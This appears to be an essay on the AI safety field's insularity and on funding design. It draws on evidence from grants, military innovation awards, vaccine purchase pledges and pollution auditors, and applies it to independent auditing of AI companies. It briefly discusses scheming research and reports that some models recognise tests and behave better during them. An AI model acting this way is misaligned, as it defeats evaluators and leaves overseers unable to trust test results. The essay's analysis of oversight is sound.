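Some critics think the field is slow to find its mistakes because its members mostly talk to one another. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in December 2025, describes a small community in London and the San Francisco Bay Area whose funders, nonprofits and AI companies share staff and offices and are linked by friendships and sometimes marriages. Many of its researchers publish on their own forums and skip peer review. Members can then mistake groupthink for truth, and a few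 ideas can dominate the field's work. Transformer is also part of this community, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

Interpretability is one of the critics' main examples. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in explaining how neural networks work internally "misguided" and blames the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Academics who study language models complain that newcomers to the field reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream research. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in 2024 that students need advisers and funders need people to give grants to.

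Research on *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, has drawn a similar complaint. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers who badly wanted a result read too much into what the animals did. Summerfield and colleagues take the danger of scheming seriously, but point out that most of the papers reporting it come from a small, overlapping group of people who already expected such behaviour.

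People in the field have a reasonable defence for bypassing peer review. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long time in AI. The SAE case partly supports this defence. DeepMind's researchers exposed the weaknesses of their own method, posted the results on a forum without waiting for a journal, and argued with a critic from a rival company in the comments. Peer review would probably have delayed both the results and the debate.

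The critics have a better case about how so many people came to work on SAEs. Linear probes were already well known, and a sceptical outside reviewer could have asked for a comparison with them in 2023. But outsiders can't question work they never see. MIRI kept its 2017 programme mostly private, and a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched the company's papers for anything unflattering. Some researchers there avoided projects they didn't expect the company to let them publish.

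## Can changing the terms of funding correct the faults of each source?

Funders can change the terms of funding without changing its source. They can make grants longer, let companies choose which problem to work on, promise to buy a product before it is on sale, or pay a company's inspectors so the company doesn't have to. Economists have studied all four, though not in AI safety. The first three mainly affect what people work on, while the fourth affects whether anyone hears about a fault.

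### Longer and freer grants

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, supports selected biomedical scientists for longer than NIH does, with more money and fewer conditions, and tolerates early failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared these scientists with similarly accomplished ones on NIH grants. The HHMI scientists wrote more heavily cited papers, but also more that hardly anyone cited. They were more likely to change the direction of their research. We would expect these results from people who take bigger risks.

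The cause of the difference is less clear. HHMI picks its scientists, so they may already have been on their way to better work, and its grants differ from NIH's in several ways. The blog Nintil suggests that the effect may be too good to be true, and adds that Azoulay himself isn't sure how well the approach would work on a larger scale, since HHMI supports a narrow elite.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 professors at large American universities to imagine receiving a grant. To separate the grant's length from its size, they varied both at random, with amounts from $100,000 to $2 million and lengths from two to ten years. Each professor picked the two most important changes the grant would make possible from a list of five: taking more risk, working faster, moving away from current work, expanding existing projects, or making results more accurate.

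Longer grants made professors more likely to choose riskier projects only if they had tenure, which means a permanent job. Across all professors, longer grants had no such effect on average. Myers and Tham suggest that professors without tenure have to impress their universities too soon for a few more years of funding to matter.

The effect was small even among tenured professors. HHMI recently extended its grants from five to seven years, saying this would let scientists take more risk. By the survey's estimate, such an extension would raise the share choosing riskier projects by only about three percentage points more among tenured professors than among the rest.

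These results don't necessarily contradict the HHMI study. Every imaginary grant in the survey could pay for any project, so a professor with a two-year grant had as much freedom as one with a ten-year grant. HHMI's results may come from that freedom or from HHMI's tolerance of failure, and the survey varied neither. The survey also recorded only what professors said they would do. Fewer than one in twenty of those invited took part, although their funding and publication records were similar to those of professors who didn't.

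Myers and Tham also asked how much money professors would give up for more time. They write the value of a grant of *A* dollars lasting *D* years as

*v* = α*A*ᵞ*D*¹⁻ᵞ,

where α is a constant for each professor, and estimate that γ is about 0.8. A professor with $1 million for five years would then give up only about $80,000 to have seven years. Some professors value time more than others do, so a funder that offers longer grants with less money will attract different applicants. Myers and Tham think that the terms of a grant matter more for who applies than for what the winners do. This fits Myers's earlier finding that it takes a lot of money to move scientists even slightly from their usual topics.

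Longer grants probably make misdirected work last longer. If a panel needs two reviews to expose it, as in the earlier illustration, this takes ten years when reviews are five years apart and 14 when they are seven years apart. Better terms also don't seem to make researchers check their own work more. Only 17% of the professors chose greater accuracy as one of their two changes, and neither more money nor more time had a clear effect on that share. A funder could perhaps ask for an early test of the main assumption and guarantee the rest of the money whatever the result, but neither study tried this.

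### Letting companies propose the problem

The US Air Force gives small companies research awards through the federal Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme. It used to specify in detail what it wanted, such as a cheap, durable replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added "Open" competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. The conventional competitions continued, so Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) could compare the two in *Opening up Military Innovation*. Rathje worked for the Air Force.

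In both kinds of competition, three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force funded the highest-scoring ones until the money ran out. Companies just above the cutoff should be about as good as those just below it, so any later difference between them probably comes from the award. The main analysis covers 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The averages below are calculated from the study's percentages.

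| Later outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of winning an Open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Military contract outside SBIR | 17% | +11.4 points | No gain |
| Venture capital investment | 7% | +12.0 points | No gain |
| Patent | 11% | +8.9 points | No gain |

The Open awards achieved this with less money. A first award was about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months in the conventional competitions.

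Winning a conventional award raised a company's chance of winning more SBIR awards, but winning an Open award did not, at least in the programme's first years. Officials worry about "SBIR mills", companies that depend on a series of these awards and have little interest in selling what they develop. The military can use SBIR technology only by signing a separate contract, so such a company can repeatedly satisfy evaluators while nobody uses its results.

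Open competitions attracted companies that were more likely than those in conventional ones to have venture capital and to be in places such as Silicon Valley. That doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, since companies that had applied to conventional competitions before also benefited from Open awards. In conventional competitions, winning led to more patenting when the Air Force described what it wanted less narrowly.

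Howell and colleagues think companies knew about useful technologies that the Air Force had not thought to ask for. Anduril, for example, won its first government contract through an Open competition in 2019 and had at least $756 million in military contracts by 2023.

Project Hindsight found that most ideas behind weapons came after somebody had defined a need. The Open programme still relied on a need, but it left companies to find one by looking for a partner in the Air Force who might buy what they developed. This corrects a fault of direction that arises when officials specify a solution without knowing what is possible. Companies may also learn early that nobody wants the product.

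A military contract or an investment still doesn't show that a problem was important. The programme also encourages companies to adapt technologies they are already developing for private customers. Open awards had larger relative effects among companies outside the defence sector. The programme may therefore do less for problems that have no private market. NIH's targeted calls for neglected topics serve almost the opposite purpose.

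### Promising to buy a vaccine

Companies neglect diseases of the poor because the patients can't pay. Also, once a company has paid for research and built a factory, buyers can press it to sell at little more than the cost of production. A company that expects this will build too small a factory or won't develop the product at all.

An *advance purchase commitment*, also called an advance market commitment, addresses both problems. Donors promise in advance to supplement the price buyers pay for any product that meets certain requirements, and the maker promises in return to keep that price low. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed this in 2004 to encourage research on vaccines for diseases such as malaria.

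The first advance market commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who all helped design the commitment, describe how it worked in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020).

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Gavi, an organisation that helps poor countries buy vaccines, ran the scheme from 2009. Gavi expected the poor countries to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that committed to supply *X* million doses a year for ten years earned the right to *X*/200 of the money. Gavi paid this out as a subsidy on the first doses it bought from that company. In exchange, the company could not charge more than $3.50 a dose.

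In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each committed to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. A company that sold all 300 million doses at the maximum price would also receive $1.05 billion from sales.

Linking the subsidy to the amount supplied was important because, if the donors had just paid extra for every dose, a company without competitors could have built a small factory and collected the whole fund slowly.

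By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, and more than 50 million children could receive it each year. Kremer and colleagues estimate that it had saved 700,000 lives by 2020, and that at the original prices it cost $83 to save a year of healthy life. The price later fell to $2.90 a dose, while the US government's price was $137. Some activists objected that even $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, but argue that, on their assumptions, $3.50 was still better than $2 if the lower price had even a 4% chance of driving the companies away.

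It is much less certain that the pledge led to any new research. A pneumococcal vaccine was already on sale in rich countries, and versions for the strains common in poor countries were in late trials. Companies had therefore done most of the research before they knew whether the donors would pay. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019. Money reserved for later suppliers may have encouraged its development, but the institute also received substantial direct support for that work. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when companies would have developed these vaccines without the pledge.

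The evidence that the pledge increased supply is better. Gavi was also buying rotavirus vaccine at around that time, without an advance commitment. Vaccination rates in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for pneumococcus than for rotavirus. Kremer and colleagues estimate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine. But this compares only two vaccines, which may have differed in other ways. *Unjournal Evals*, a public evaluation of the paper, recommended further checks on how robust the estimates are.

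A pledge that increases supply may be far too small to start research. If a company must spend another $300 million on a nearly finished vaccine with an 80% chance of success, it would need to expect at least $375 million in profit from a successful vaccine to justify the spending. If the same sum bought only a 10% chance of a completely new vaccine, the company would need to expect at least $3 billion. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) find that the best terms depend heavily on how far along a product is in development.

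Politics also favours products that are nearly ready. Their makers have the most reason to lobby for a pledge, and politicians may not want to put effort into a vaccine that will arrive after they leave office. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching pledges for distant and nearly finished products together, so that politicians get some quick successes.

A pledge therefore mainly helps correct the direction of research. It also protects donors from paying for misdirected research, because a company that fails to produce a suitable vaccine receives nothing. The donors could still write the wrong requirements and pay for a vaccine that nobody needs. Asking each country to pay part of the price helps prevent this, since a country is less likely to order something it can't use. But a pledge doesn't help the company find out sooner that its research is misdirected, which a good surrogate endpoint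 might do.

### Nonprofits that charge fees

Manifund covers most of its costs with its 5% fee, and other AI safety organisations might also be able to charge their users, for example for courses, shared offices or help with recruitment. No one has tested whether such fees improve a nonprofit's work. A course provider could find out by charging a randomly chosen half of its applicants, then comparing how much each group learned and what work they went on to do. The fee might discourage people who didn't much want the course, but it might also exclude good students who couldn't afford it.

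### Paying the people who check

An inspector who depends on a company for income has a reason to overlook its faults. Since 1996, many industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire auditors to measure their pollution every year. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred them from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed their certificates to be revoked for inaccurate reports. But plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so the auditors probably skipped some of them.

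Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A random half came under new rules:

- Each plant had to accept an auditor chosen at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring.
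- Independent engineers repeated some readings without warning, and auditors knew that each had a 20% chance of a check.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old rules, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, when 59% did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80%.

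Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest auditors. Plants under the new rules also polluted less. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, reduced their pollution the most.

This reform corrected slow detection, because the regulator had been receiving reports that hid the problem. The researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool and the repeated readings together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

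This example uses invented figures to show how the parts might work together. Suppose an evaluator earns €2 million a year from an AI company and has a 50% chance of losing the contract if it reports a serious fault. Reporting the fault therefore costs it an expected €1 million. If somebody else assigns and pays the evaluator, that cost disappears. If repeated tests also catch 20% of false reports, and an evaluator that is caught loses €10 million of future work, a false report costs it an expected €2 million.

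### The auditors of AI companies

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four safeguards: internal controls on AI models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

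The accord has no legal force, as Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. It also does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the accord will have the same weakness as Gujarat's old audit system.

The few existing arrangements vary. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture also works with another part of the company to get businesses to use Anthropic's AI tools. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". METR, which had recently raised commitments of about $71 million, took no payment from OpenAI for its work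 on the Hugging Face breach.

Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR still needs AI companies to let it test unreleased models, and they give it free computing power. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that evaluators may own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one later. A central pool of funding wouldn't remove these conflicts either.

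A pool wouldn't give evaluators enough time either. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model, but got only four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A company that controls access can limit what evaluators find even if it doesn't pay them, so a pool would need rules on time and access.

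Industries have set up joint inspection before. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe it as the beginning of TÜV, the German system of independent safety inspection. Because the association insured the boilers, it presumably had a financial reason to find faults before they caused an explosion. By contrast, an AI company's auditor loses little if it misses a danger that harms other people.

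Some people want governments to license evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could start approving whatever AI companies do to keep them as clients. California passed two laws in 2026 that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. But Gujarat's auditors also needed certificates, and many of their reports were still false. Licensing probably needs to come with a change in who chooses and pays the evaluator, or at least regular checks on the results.

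Random assignment would be harder in AI. Freedman estimates that the field has only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and an expert on biological weapons can't simply replace an expert on deception by AI models. A central body could still choose at random among the few with the right skills.

Using repeated tests as a check is a bigger problem. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar results, so a large difference suggests that one of them made a mistake or lied. AI evaluators don't have such a reliable measurement. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether test results are a good guide to how a model behaves in other settings. Some models also recognise tests and behave better during them. A second evaluator could find out whether the first had skipped a test or left out a bad result, but both could honestly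 miss the same danger. Better terms of payment can make evaluators more willing to report what they find, but finding such dangers also requires better tests.

Gujarat's plants also had reason to act on an honest report, because the regulator could fine them, close them or cut off their water and electricity. The accord has no such penalties. Its auditors will report to a committee of each company's own board, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems.
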